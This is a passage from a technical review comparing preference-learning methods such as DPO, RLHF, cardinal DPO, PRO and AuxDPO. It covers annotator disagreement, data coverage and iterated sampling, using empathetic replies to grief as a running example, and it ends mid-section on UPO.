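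The theorem shows that an algorithm can't always succeed, but it doesn't show how often ordinal training fails in practice. It also applies only when doing better on some prompts means doing worse on others. If one feasible model gave the best answer to every prompt, order alone would identify it. Whitfill and Slocum do find signs of such trade-offs in ordinary training. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run, and 27% ended with a higher loss than they started with, even though the average loss fell.

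The theorem also assumes that each label correctly identifies the better response. If people make random errors, but fewer when the gap between responses is large, then repeated labels contain information about the gap's size. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Bradley-Terry, so Whitfill and Slocum need their separate argument about spelling and medical advice to do so. They also show that the rewards representing a developer's preferences are unique up to a shift for each prompt and a single scale factor shared by all prompts. When noise varies by prompt, choice rates leave a separate scale factor for each prompt undetermined, so they can't determine trade-offs between prompts.

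This theorem is the best theoretical support so far for the claim that MLE methods can't maximise non-binary objectives without additional data. But it covers every algorithm that uses ordinal labels, including RLHF, as well as methods such as REBEL when the score gaps they fit come from a reward model trained on ordinal labels.

### Asking labellers what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum propose collecting cardinal feedback by asking labellers how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with experience of labelling for language models, at an average of about $15 an hour. The labellers judged over 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and from Anthropic's dialogue data. For each pair, they ranked the responses and entered the most they would be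 happy to pay for the improvement. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than ranking alone, though Whitfill and Slocum call this figure anecdotal.

Cardinal DPO (CDPO) then fits these amounts. If $w$ is the stated amount for moving from response $y$ to response $y'$, the loss for the pair is

$$\big(\beta\rho(y') - \beta\rho(y) - w\big)^2$$

where $\rho$ is again the log ratio to the reference policy. In the earlier example of the grieving user, the two replies had a margin of 0.7. If the labeller's amount, after rescaling, were 0.4, the next update would narrow the margin, and if it were 3, the update would widen it. The loss is the same regression that REBEL uses, except that the targets come from people. A DPO-style method can therefore learn graded differences from a fixed dataset once the labels contain them.

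On held-out pairs, the mean squared error between the margins and the labellers' stated amounts was 55.9% lower for CDPO than for DPO. An advantage for CDPO is to be expected here, because only CDPO was trained to minimise this error. The result suggests that the labellers' amounts followed some pattern, but it is little evidence of whether they measure what people value.

Three further experiments compared the resulting models.

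| Experiment | Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two models that differ on three prompts | Selects the model the labeller prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Simulated labels, 7-billion-parameter model | Mean reward, relative to DPO | 1 | About 1.5 |
| Human labels, 7-billion-parameter model | Ranks held-out pairs correctly | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| | The same, weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
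| | The same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| | The same, stylistic differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| | Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The experiment with three prompts is the most direct test of the theorem, because with so few differences a labeller can judge which model is better overall. The two methods disagreed in only 48 of 401 cases. In those 48, CDPO selected the preferred model 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a case counted as a success for both methods when the labeller was indifferent. Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results, so the effect may be somewhat inflated.

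The simulation treated a reward model's scores as ground truth. CDPO trained on the exact difference between two responses' scores, while DPO trained only on which score was higher. CDPO earned more reward after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000, and its advantage was largest on pairs with large score gaps. The simulation is a best case for CDPO, since real people don't give noise-free amounts on the evaluation's scale.

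With human labels, the gains were much smaller, and neither method ranked held-out pairs much more accurately than chance (50%). The results varied a lot with $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65% of pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34% correctly. The win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose by 55% in relative terms, but from a very low base. Scores barely changed on the knowledge tests MMLU and AGIEval and on TruthfulQA, which tests for common falsehoods.

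The most interesting result for empathy is that DPO did better on stylistic differences. Whitfill and Slocum had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, sort the pairs into substance and style, and their instructions counted tone as style. They regard DPO's effort on style as wasted because labellers would pay little for style. But if a developer wants warmer replies, cardinal training could shift effort away from warmth unless labellers would pay a lot for it. Cardinal data would let the developer weigh empathy against accuracy, but it might show that labellers place little value on empathy.

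### Whether stated amounts are cardinal

The method assumes that an improvement worth \$5 matters five times as much as one worth \$1. Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary rating scales lack this proportionality, since a score of 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5. Money has it only if utility is quasi-linear, meaning each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. This assumption is reasonable for small sums, but less so for an answer that prevents a medical emergency.

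The labellers didn't actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum cite research in experimental economics which found that hypothetical amounts aren't very different from real ones. Overstating every amount by the same factor wouldn't change which model is best, but overstating some improvements more than others could. For example, people might well overstate what they'd pay for a compassionate reply because it makes them look kind.

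The dataset mixes values that labellers gave in money with values they gave relative to a reference improvement fixed at 1. Dividing each person's amounts by their standard deviation makes the numbers comparable only if everyone cares equally strongly on average. Each training example came from one labeller, and in a separate check labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

A direct test would check whether the amounts add up. If a labeller would pay \$1 to move from reply A to reply B, and \$2 to move from B to C, then a move from A to C should be worth \$3. None of the three data-quality checks in the paper tests this. The experiment with three prompts comes closest, since adding up the amounts for separate prompts predicted the preferred model better than DPO did. So the amounts contain useful information about how strong a preference is, but we don't have good evidence that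 they form a cardinal scale. Empathy adds a further problem, because the amounts come from a labeller rather than the person who is grieving.

### When people disagree

So far, the labels have come from people with the same preferences. Now suppose 60% of users prefer reply A by 1 unit, and 40% prefer reply B by 4 units. On average, B is better by $0.4 \times 4 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1$ unit. If everyone always chooses the reply they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a method that fits these labels will favour A even though B is better on average.

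With Bradley-Terry noise, the result reverses. Users who prefer A by 1 unit choose it 73.1% of the time, and users who prefer B by 4 units choose A only 1.8% of the time. The overall rate for A is

$$0.6 \times 0.731 + 0.4 \times 0.018 = 0.446$$

so B now wins. People with weak preferences make more mistakes, which reduces their influence. But the verdict depends on how noisy people are. If we double all the gaps, which is the same as halving the noise, people choose A 52.9% of the time and A wins again. And even when the winner is right, the size is wrong, because DPO would read a rate of 44.6% as a lead of only 0.22 for B, when the true average lead is 1.

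Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) study DPO with a mixed population in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They take the average reward across types of user as the goal, but show that with plenty of data DPO instead ranks responses by their Borda count. Up to a constant, a response's Borda count is its win rate against the other responses in the dataset, as in Guo and colleagues' version of the DPO loss, here averaged over all annotators.

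A Borda count depends on the mix of responses in the dataset. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, whose average rewards are 4.5, 5 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first response above the second, which is best on average, although no user's preferences have changed. Collecting more data with the same mix of responses wouldn't correct this.

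They also show how DPO can favour a compromise that few people care for. In their example, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones, and a third slightly prefer medium ones:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for users who want long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for users who want short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for users who want medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
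| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, but they win 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so DPO ranks them first. Empathy could easily follow this pattern, in which case DPO might train a policy to give everyone moderately sympathetic replies.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the mix of responses matters by estimating rewards for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136, so most rankings were stable. However, these were survey answers split by political group, and tastes in chatbot replies could be distributed quite differently.

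### What annotator information adds

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons. A little information about annotators helps. If the dataset links pairs of labels from the same person, a developer can estimate how much the reward gap $\Delta$ between two responses varies across people, and then correct the choice probability that DPO assumes:

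$$p \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\text{Var}(\Delta)$$

In the 60/40 example, the average gap for A is −1 and its variance is 6. Without the correction, DPO's formula predicts that people with this average gap choose A 26.9% of the time. The correction raises the prediction to 54.2%, which is too high but closer to the true rate of 44.6%. In a small simulation by Shirali and colleagues, where three types of user wanted different responses, plain DPO favoured a response in the middle, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward.

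If every type of user labels every pair, exact recovery is possible, by a neat piece of algebra. Since $\sigma(z)/\sigma(-z) = e^z$, the odds that all types choose A, given that they all agree, are

$$\prod_u \frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u}$$

The exponent is the sum of everyone's gaps, so a DPO-style loss on the unanimous pairs can recover the average. But it discards every pair on which anyone disagrees, which would be about 72% of the labels for one user who prefers A by 1 and another who prefers B by 4. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of user, any loss of this direct form that finds the right policy must discard the disagreements. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type, average their scores and relabel the pairs, after which ordinary DPO works.

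The test of unanimous labels used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and three simulated types of user who preferred different response lengths. DPO's ranking agreed with the true average reward on 67.4% of test pairs with labels from random users and 71.7% with unanimous labels. For a reward model, agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. Both methods gained 4.3 points, which fits the theory that the missing annotator information is a problem for RLHF too.

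### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose, at worst, when people disagree. They use distortion, a measure from social choice theory (the study of how groups combine their preferences). Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 means that the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half of it.

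In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a number $\kappa$ sets how consistently people choose. At $\kappa = 5$, someone for whom one response is worth 1 and the other 0 picks the better response 99.3% of the time. If each user gives only one comparison, the distortion of any method is at least

$$\frac{\kappa}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\kappa}}{1 - e^{-\kappa}}$$

This is 1.08 at $\kappa = 1$ and 2.53 at $\kappa = 5$, so the problem gets worse as people choose more consistently. Consistent people produce nearly the same labels for a mild preference as for a strong one. With noisy choices, the logistic curve is almost a straight line over the relevant range, so choice rates follow average utility closely.

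Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, treats training as a game between two policies and looks for one that no rival can beat more than half of the time. Its distortion is about $\kappa/2$ for large $\kappa$, which is the best possible growth rate. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, have a distortion of at least about $\kappa$ when the policy can move freely away from the reference policy. When the policy has to stay near the reference policy, their worst-case distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$, and it is unbounded if the two responses in a pair are sampled together instead of independently.

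These are worst cases, and the loss may be much smaller in an ordinary population. Some of the worst-case loss comes from the data, since no algorithm can beat the lower bound with one comparison per user. The rest comes from fitting a single Bradley-Terry model to everyone, and a different algorithm can avoid some of it with the same labels.

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a more optimistic result for binary data. It replaces the logistic loss with a classification loss when combining people's choices, and proves that under mild assumptions this gives the correct order of average utilities. In simulations with artificial personas, disagreement with the population's true preferences fell from 12% under standard RLHF to 8%. The assumptions must exclude populations like the 60/40 example with low noise, where most choices favour A but B has the higher average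 utility. Finding out whether preferences about empathy are that lopsided would take other data, because anonymous binary labels can't show it.

### Three-way choices and repeated questions

Binary choices can even hide that people disagree. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves this with a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. Each response in any pair then wins 50% of the time, just as it would if nobody had a preference.

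Adding a third option can distinguish these populations. Suppose half of users want as much sympathy as possible and the other half want as little as possible. On a three-step scale, each step up is worth 2 units more to the first group and 2 units less to the second.

| | Plain reply | Moderate reply | Effusive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate in any two-way comparison | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Share of three-way choices, divided users | 44.1% | 11.7% | 44.1% |
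| Share of three-way choices, indifferent users | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Chidambaram and colleagues use a theorem from econometrics to show that this works in general. If there are enough users, the whole distribution of tastes can be recovered from one choice per user among three responses. The theorem requires rewards to be a weighted sum of known features, the responses to vary enough in those features, and the users' tastes to be independent of the responses they see. A neural reward model doesn't obviously satisfy the first condition, and they leave open whether the result holds for more general rewards.

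They then tested the idea with simulated users who each made one choice among short personality descriptions. Two of the three types of user had opposite tastes. An algorithm that sorts users into types and trains a DPO policy for each was 58.4% accurate on both opposed types with three-way choices, compared with 51.5% and 55.0% with two-way choices. On the third type, two-way choices did slightly better, at 65.1% against 63.4%. When the algorithm was given each user's type and plenty of data, accuracy was between 71% and 77.3%. Part of the gain from three-way choices may have nothing to do with the theorem, because a choice among three options contains more information than a choice between two.

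The paper's subtitle, "the necessity of ternary preferences", is too strong as a general statement. Chidambaram and colleagues themselves show that many varied binary labels from each user would also reveal that user's tastes, although the number needed grows with the number of parameters in the reward function.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that a 50/50 split in anonymous labels can have three different causes. Everyone may be choosing at random, two groups may have firm and opposite views, or the replies may be tied and the form doesn't let people say so. Letting annotators abstain reveals the ties, and asking the same person the same question twice separates lasting disagreement from noise. In the 60/40 example with Bradley-Terry noise, two random people disagree 49% of the time, while one person who answers twice gives different answers 25% of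 the time. The 24-point difference comes from lasting differences between people.

Repeated labels could also reveal the size of a preference. Gölz and colleagues note that if one person compared each pair many times, fitting a Bradley-Terry model would recover that person's utilities up to a shift. This depends on the person judging the pair afresh each time. Someone who remembers her earlier answer will probably repeat it, and so look more certain than she is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on synthetic data, where that can't happen.

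Response times may be a cheaper source of information about preference strength, since people often decide faster when one option is clearly better. They are a rough measure, because long replies take longer to read and some annotators are slow. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a way to learn from comparisons ranked by preference strength, and a developer could use response times to rank them. The method has the same theoretical guarantees as Bradley-Terry about what the data can determine, but the extra information gives better estimates of strength from a limited number of labels.

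| What binary labels leave out | Extra data that could supply it | What the remedy depends on |
|---|---|---|
| How much better one response is, on a scale shared by all prompts | Intensity ratings, such as stated willingness to pay | Labellers use the scale consistently across prompts |
| How strongly one person prefers a response | Repeated labels on the same pair from that person | Independent answers, and a known link between noise and strength |
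| Whether disagreement is lasting or random | Two labels on the same pair from the same person | Independent answers |
| Whether a pair is tied or incomparable | An option to abstain | Annotators use it when they have no preference |
| The average reward across different people | Annotator identity or type, with labels from every type | Agreement that the average is the right goal |
| The distribution of tastes in the population | Three-way choices or rankings, at least one per user | Rewards that are a weighted sum of known features, and varied responses |
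| A rough order of strong and weak preferences | Response times | Corrections for reading time and for slow annotators |

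## Theory on what a fixed dataset leaves out

Richer labels can show how strongly people prefer one reply to another, but they add nothing about replies that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies, A, B and C, and the dataset compares only A and B, with A preferred. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta$ at 0.1, these two policies have the same loss:

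| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.6 | 0.02 |
| Probability of B | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| Probability of C | 0.1 | 0.97 |
| Ratio of A to B | 2 | 2 |
| DPO loss | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| KL divergence from the reference policy | 0.20 | 0.94 |

The second policy writes C almost ten times as often as the first, but the data provide no basis for choosing between them, whether C is the empathetic reply or an insult.

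Sampling with a scorer could find C. The first policy produces C one time in ten, so 25 samples have a 93% chance of including it at least once. A scorer that rewards empathy would give C a high score, and a policy gradient would then make it more likely. But this works only if the policy already produces C sometimes. If C's probability were one in a million, even 480,000 samples for this one prompt would probably miss it. The scorer also has to score C accurately, and the score from a reward model trained only on A and B would be a guess.

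In a real language model, the same parameters set the probability of every reply, so training on A and B also changes the probability of C. No label constrains that change, so its direction depends on how the network generalises.

### Likelihood underdetermination

Guo and colleagues call this problem likelihood underdetermination. It also affects the labelled pair, because both responses can lose probability without changing the loss, as in the first section's example. In practice, both often lose probability. According to Guo and colleagues, this happens because a fine-tuned model starts by giving both responses far more probability than it gives meaningless text, and further training erodes some of what it learned. Once the gap between the two responses is wide, the DPO gradient is close to zero and no longer pushes the chosen response's probability back up.

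Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response has the larger effect on the loss. Driving its probability towards zero minimises the loss for a pair as long as the chosen response keeps some probability. In their illustration, the reference policy gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. If training moved these to 0.2 and 0.001, the ratio of chosen to rejected would rise from 4 to 200 and the loss would fall. But the policy would be half as likely to write the chosen response, and the total probability of replies outside the pair would rise from 0.5 to 0.799.

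Guo and colleagues trace the problem to the regulariser in their version of the DPO loss, the part that contains no labels. Writing $r$ for the implicit reward and $\mathcal{B}(p)$ for a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the regulariser is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2 \sim \mu}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\mathcal{B}(\tfrac{1}{2})\,\|\,\mathcal{B}(\sigma(r(y_1) - r(y_2)))\big)\Big]$$

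This penalises any difference in implicit reward between two responses. If $\mu$ covers every possible response, the penalty is zero only when the policy equals the reference policy, so it keeps the policy from drifting. Standard DPO computes the penalty only on the labelled pairs, where it depends on the same ratios as the rest of the loss.

Because the regulariser needs no labels, it can also include responses that nobody has labelled. Guo and colleagues' method, Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO), groups these into a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total for the labelled responses. This requires no new text and almost no extra compute. In one version for pairs, PRO is equivalent to DPO with added comparisons in which the hyper response ties with every labelled response.

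For the three replies, this version has a single best policy of (0.52, 0.18, 0.30) when $\beta = 1$, half of the sampling weight is on A and B, and A is always preferred. Ordinary DPO has no best policy here. It would keep lowering B's probability relative to A's and leave C's probability undetermined.

PRO still doesn't measure whether C is good. With the full regulariser, every unseen response ends up at the same multiple of its reference probability, and the hyper response fixes only their total probability. If C stood for a thousand unseen replies, some kind and some rude, PRO would limit their combined gain in probability but wouldn't favour the kind ones.

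Limiting the drift seems to help in practice. When Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's dialogue data, responses became much longer and the win rate fell during training with DPO, while both stayed steady with PRO. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 19.2 with DPO and 29.0 with the pairwise version of PRO.

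Cho and colleagues' fix, Bounded-DPO, replaces the policy's probability for the rejected response with a weighted average of that probability and the reference policy's. The average can't reach zero, so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss by only a limited amount. They prove that the chosen response keeps at least a set fraction of its original probability if the loss falls at every step and the dataset has one pair per prompt. But with a single pair, the best policy under this loss gives the chosen response a probability of 1. The method therefore removes the ambiguity by giving every unseen reply, including C, a probability of 0.

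### Data coverage

Coverage is the extent to which a dataset includes the responses a trained policy might write. Swamy and colleagues report that Yuda Song and colleagues proved in *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) that DPO and IPO need stronger coverage than RLHF. The reason is that RLHF estimates the KL penalty on responses the policy writes during training, so the second policy in the table above would receive a penalty nearly five times as large as the first. DPO uses only the log ratios of the labelled responses.

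*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes the coverage condition, which requires that no policy the model could become gives any response more than some fixed multiple of its reference probability. If the reference policy makes three replies equally likely, the multiple is 3, because no probability can exceed 1. For real text the condition is extremely hard to meet. The chosen condolence reply in the first section had a log probability of −42 under the reference policy, so a policy that almost always wrote it would make it about $10^{18}$ times as likely.

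One remedy is to add the missing KL penalty to DPO and estimate it on fresh samples from the policy, which need no new labels or scores. The penalty would favour the first policy in the table over the second, but identifying C as the empathetic reply would also require a scorer.

Later work has found that coverage explains only part of the difference between DPO and RLHF. Swamy and colleagues, three of whom worked on the 2024 paper, note that adding the KL penalty didn't completely close the gap to fully online methods, and that SimPO, a relative of DPO, performs well without any reference policy. In their own experiments, both methods used the same regulariser, so it can't explain why online training did better. Gopalan and colleagues add that the 2024 paper's counterexample shows that a bad policy can have an almost correct implicit reward, but not that DPO would ever produce that policy.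 Their own example shows that DPO can fail even when coverage is perfect.

### When the model can't represent the preferences

In that example, a policy chooses among three replies with probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, where $\theta$ is its only adjustable parameter. For empathy, the replies could be polite, empathetic and cold, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. Raising $\theta$ makes the polite reply more likely and the empathetic one less likely. The policy is misspecified, meaning that no value of $\theta$ can reproduce the true rewards.

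Suppose there is unlimited data that fits the Bradley-Terry model, but nearly all of it compares the polite reply with the cold one. People prefer the polite reply 73% of the time. To match that rate, DPO has to raise $\theta$, which makes the empathetic reply less likely. The results below use $\beta = 10$.

| | Polite | Empathetic | Cold | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 |
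| DPO, nearly all pairs polite against cold | 0.367 | 0.301 | 0.332 | 0.968 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally common | 0.319 | 0.348 | 0.333 | 1.014 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.316 | 0.351 | 0.333 | 1.018 |

With lopsided data, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training. No label is misleading, and the reference policy gives each of the three replies an equal chance, so coverage is as good as it can be. The harm comes from training a policy with only one parameter on a lopsided mix of comparisons. A developer whose data mostly contrast polite replies with rude ones could see a milder form of this, although a language model is far less constrained because it has billions of parameters.

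Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO generally finds the closest reward function that the policy can represent, and that the number of comparisons for each pair determines what counts as close. Their repair, AuxDPO, gives each labelled response an adjustable correction $\delta$, so that the loss for a pair becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) + \delta(y_w) - r(y_l) - \delta(y_l)\big)$$

A penalty restricts the corrections to parts of the reward that the policy can't act on. In the example, the polite and empathetic replies must therefore have the same correction. AuxDPO can then split the true rewards (1, 2, 0) into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can represent, and a correction of (1.5, 1.5, 0). The resulting policy is (0.317, 0.350, 0.333), almost the same as RLHF's. AuxDPO uses the same pairs as DPO.

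The proof requires a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, and the practical version only approximates the restriction with a penalty. If there are fewer labelled responses than parameters, an exact restriction could force every correction to zero and reduce the method to DPO, so the method's behaviour depends heavily on the penalty's weight. The experiments are encouraging, though they test knowledge rather than tone. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 25.4% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before training, 27.1% after training on UltraFeedback with DPO, and 39.3% after training on the same data with AuxDPO.

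In RLHF, the reward model, the policy, or both can be misspecified. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare RLHF and DPO in each of these cases. They assume preferences that fit Bradley-Terry, unlimited pairs drawn from the reference policy, and perfect optimisation. They judge each policy by its true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model can't |
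|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the best policy | Both reach the best policy | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either can be better |

DPO does better than RLHF when the reward model is the limiting factor. Suppose a small reward model can't distinguish warm replies from cloying ones, but the larger policy can. RLHF passes every preference through the reward model, so the policy trains on a reward that has lost the distinction. DPO keeps the distinction because it fits the policy directly to the preference pairs. This is a realistic risk for a subtle quality like empathy, particularly if a developer uses a small reward model to save money.

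If only the policy model is too limited, RLHF can find the best policy that model can represent, while DPO may produce a worse one for the reason Gopalan and colleagues' example illustrates. Fresh samples don't always fix this. In a case Shi and colleagues construct, online DPO with a sampler designed for the purpose does no better than ordinary DPO. When the policy and reward models are both too limited but can represent the same rewards, RLHF and DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

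Their experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model agreed with the theory. RLHF did better than online DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, and worse when they trained only the last part of the reward model. The models were small and deliberately weakened, so these results don't show which case is typical of large models.

### Whether judging is simpler than writing

A policy has a harder job than a reward model even when both are the same size. A reward model reads a finished reply and scores it. A policy has to choose the first word before the rest exists, so its probability for that word must reflect every way the reply could continue. Shi and colleagues write the value that the policy has to learn for an opening as

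$$q = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

where the average runs over the reference policy's continuations. Suppose that after "I'm sorry", the reference policy continues with a kind reply worth 2 in 20% of cases and with boilerplate worth 0 in the rest. With $\beta = 1$, the value of the opening is 0.82. If the reference policy wrote the kind reply half of the time, the value would be 1.43. The definition of kindness hasn't changed, but the policy has a different number to learn.

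This can make DPO need more data. Shi and colleagues study a two-token task in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward for the first token. A reward model can take advantage of this, so its squared error shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$ for $n$ pairs. DPO's error shrinks only as $d/n$, because combining the reward with the reference policy's behavior brings in all the features. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, the reward model's error would be about 14 times smaller, ignoring constants.

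But the estimator that achieves the faster rate is generally hard to compute. The proof that DPO can't do better also requires at least roughly $d^2$ pairs, and with that many, the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's. The theorem doesn't cover three or more tokens, though Shi and colleagues expect the general idea to hold.

Swamy and colleagues use the same difference to explain reinforcement learning's advantage. They argue that judging is simpler to learn than writing, and call this a generation-verification gap. If neural networks learn simple functions from less data, then training a reward model first narrows the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. They prove that, under further assumptions, a likelihood method restricted to the smaller set would match RLHF, but the only convenient way they know to impose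 that restriction is to train a reward model and then optimise a policy against it.

They tested the idea on summarisation. Reward models much smaller than the policy were almost as good as full-sized ones at choosing the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is fairly simple. They then tried two tasks where judging should be about as hard as writing, and predicted that online training would lose its advantage. For two-word summaries, a round of online DPO raised the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. The other task used the text metric ROUGE-L as the reward. A judge has to know the human reference summary to predict this score, and a writer who knew it could copy it. Online training didn't improve the scores on this task, although a second pass of offline DPO did slightly better, so the scores could still improve.

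The predictions held, but other explanations also fit the results. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset covers a larger share of them. The coverage theory would therefore also predict a smaller gap. A reward model for ROUGE-L may be inaccurate on prompts whose reference summaries it hasn't seen. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this hypothesis than against its rivals.

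Whether empathy has a generation-verification gap probably depends on what the scorer measures. Most people can tell that five productivity tips are a cold reply to news of a death, even if they would struggle to write a good one. Scoring general warmth may therefore be like scoring summaries, with a few features accounting for most of the judgement. Scoring how well a reply fits the person is more like the ROUGE-L case, because a judge needs much the same knowledge as a writer to tell whether this user wants to talk about his father or get through a working day.

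An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could train judges of several sizes on empathy ratings, use each judge to pick the best of, say, 25 replies from the same policy, and have the people who wrote the prompts rate the winners. If small judges did as well as large ones, and all of them chose clearly better replies than a random pick, judging would be the simpler task. A second comparison would give some judges information about the user. If judges were accurate only with that information, the hard part would be knowing the person, and sampling more replies wouldn't help much. The theory also predicts that online training's advantage over offline training on the same pairs will shrink as the number of pairs grows very large.

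### How well implicit rewards generalise

A DPO-trained policy can also act as a judge, because its implicit reward scores any response. If those scores were reliable for new responses, a developer could find C without a separate reward model. But Shi and colleagues cite experiments on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models by Noam Razin and colleagues, in which DPO learned the reward less well than RLHF's reward models did.

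Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause by training three reward models from the same starting model on the same pairs. The first was an ordinary reward model that gave each summary a single score. The second scored a summary by the sum of the policy's log probabilities, and the third by DPO's log ratio between the policy and the reference policy. The ordinary reward model fitted held-out pairs best, and DPO's implicit reward fitted them worst. The order was the same when the researchers used the models to pick the best of many new summaries.

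DPO's implicit reward was therefore already worse on familiar kinds of responses, and the same causes may explain its weakness on new ones. Building a score word by word reduced accuracy somewhat, and the reference policy reduced it more. Using the implicit reward to choose among the DPO policy's own samples still improved the win rate, so it did contain useful information. But a developer looking for empathetic replies that the dataset lacks would probably do better with a separate judge.

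### What repeated sampling does to the optimum

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy fills gaps in the data, but it also changes what the method learns. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, mainly for IPO because its best policy has an exact formula:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w_\mu(y)/\beta}$$

Here $w_\mu(y)$ is the rate at which $y$ beats responses drawn from the sampling distribution $\mu$. The order of the responses can depend on $\mu$ unless preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues construct an example in which one response is clearly best, yet changing only $\mu$ can move it to any rank except last.

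Even when the order is stable, sampling affects how concentrated the policy becomes. Under some further conditions, comparing good responses with each other more often widens the gaps between them, so the policy produces the top one more often and the others less. This helps if the top response is best for everyone, but it reduces variety.

These effects can build up when developers repeat the process, using each new policy to generate the next round of responses and sometimes as the next reference policy. Chen and colleagues prove that if the latest policy always becomes the reference policy and people always rank the responses in the same order, the policy eventually produces only the top-ranked response. Keeping part of the original reference policy prevents complete collapse, but the policy can still come close to it when $\beta$ is small and most responses come from the current policy.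 A model trained this way for empathy could end up giving every grieving user the same sympathetic reply.

A different problem is that training can fail to settle when preferences form a cycle. Annotators might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its advice, and C to A for its brevity. Suppose the preferred response in each pair wins 80% of the time, and each round's reference policy is an equal blend, on a log scale, of the latest policy and a fixed uniform one. If all the responses come from the latest policy, training never settles when $\beta$ is below 0.2. Drawing half of them from a fixed uniform source lowers that threshold to 0.1.

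Chen and colleagues simulated the process on preferences built from the human ratings in HelpSteer, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities. They compared each pair on one randomly chosen quality and found 118 cyclic sets of four responses and 4,924 with a consistent order. Choosing the quality at random makes cycles more likely, so the real share of cyclic sets may be lower. Relying more on the latest policy produced larger swings in the cyclic sets and less variety in the others. Chen and colleagues report similar dynamics for DPO and recommend mixing in older responses, keeping a fixed reference policy and making smaller updates.

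## Controlled experiments with scored objectives

Badrinath and colleagues, who wrote the sentence about empathy, also scored the responses in a preference dataset for toxicity and readability, trained models with several methods, and compared the methods on those scores. Their own method, Unified Preference Optimization (UPO), did best. DPO and a multi-objective version of it did worse than the models had done before preference training.

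### How UPO works

UPO adds a score-weighted likelihood term to a preference loss, usually KTO. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha A(x,y)/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

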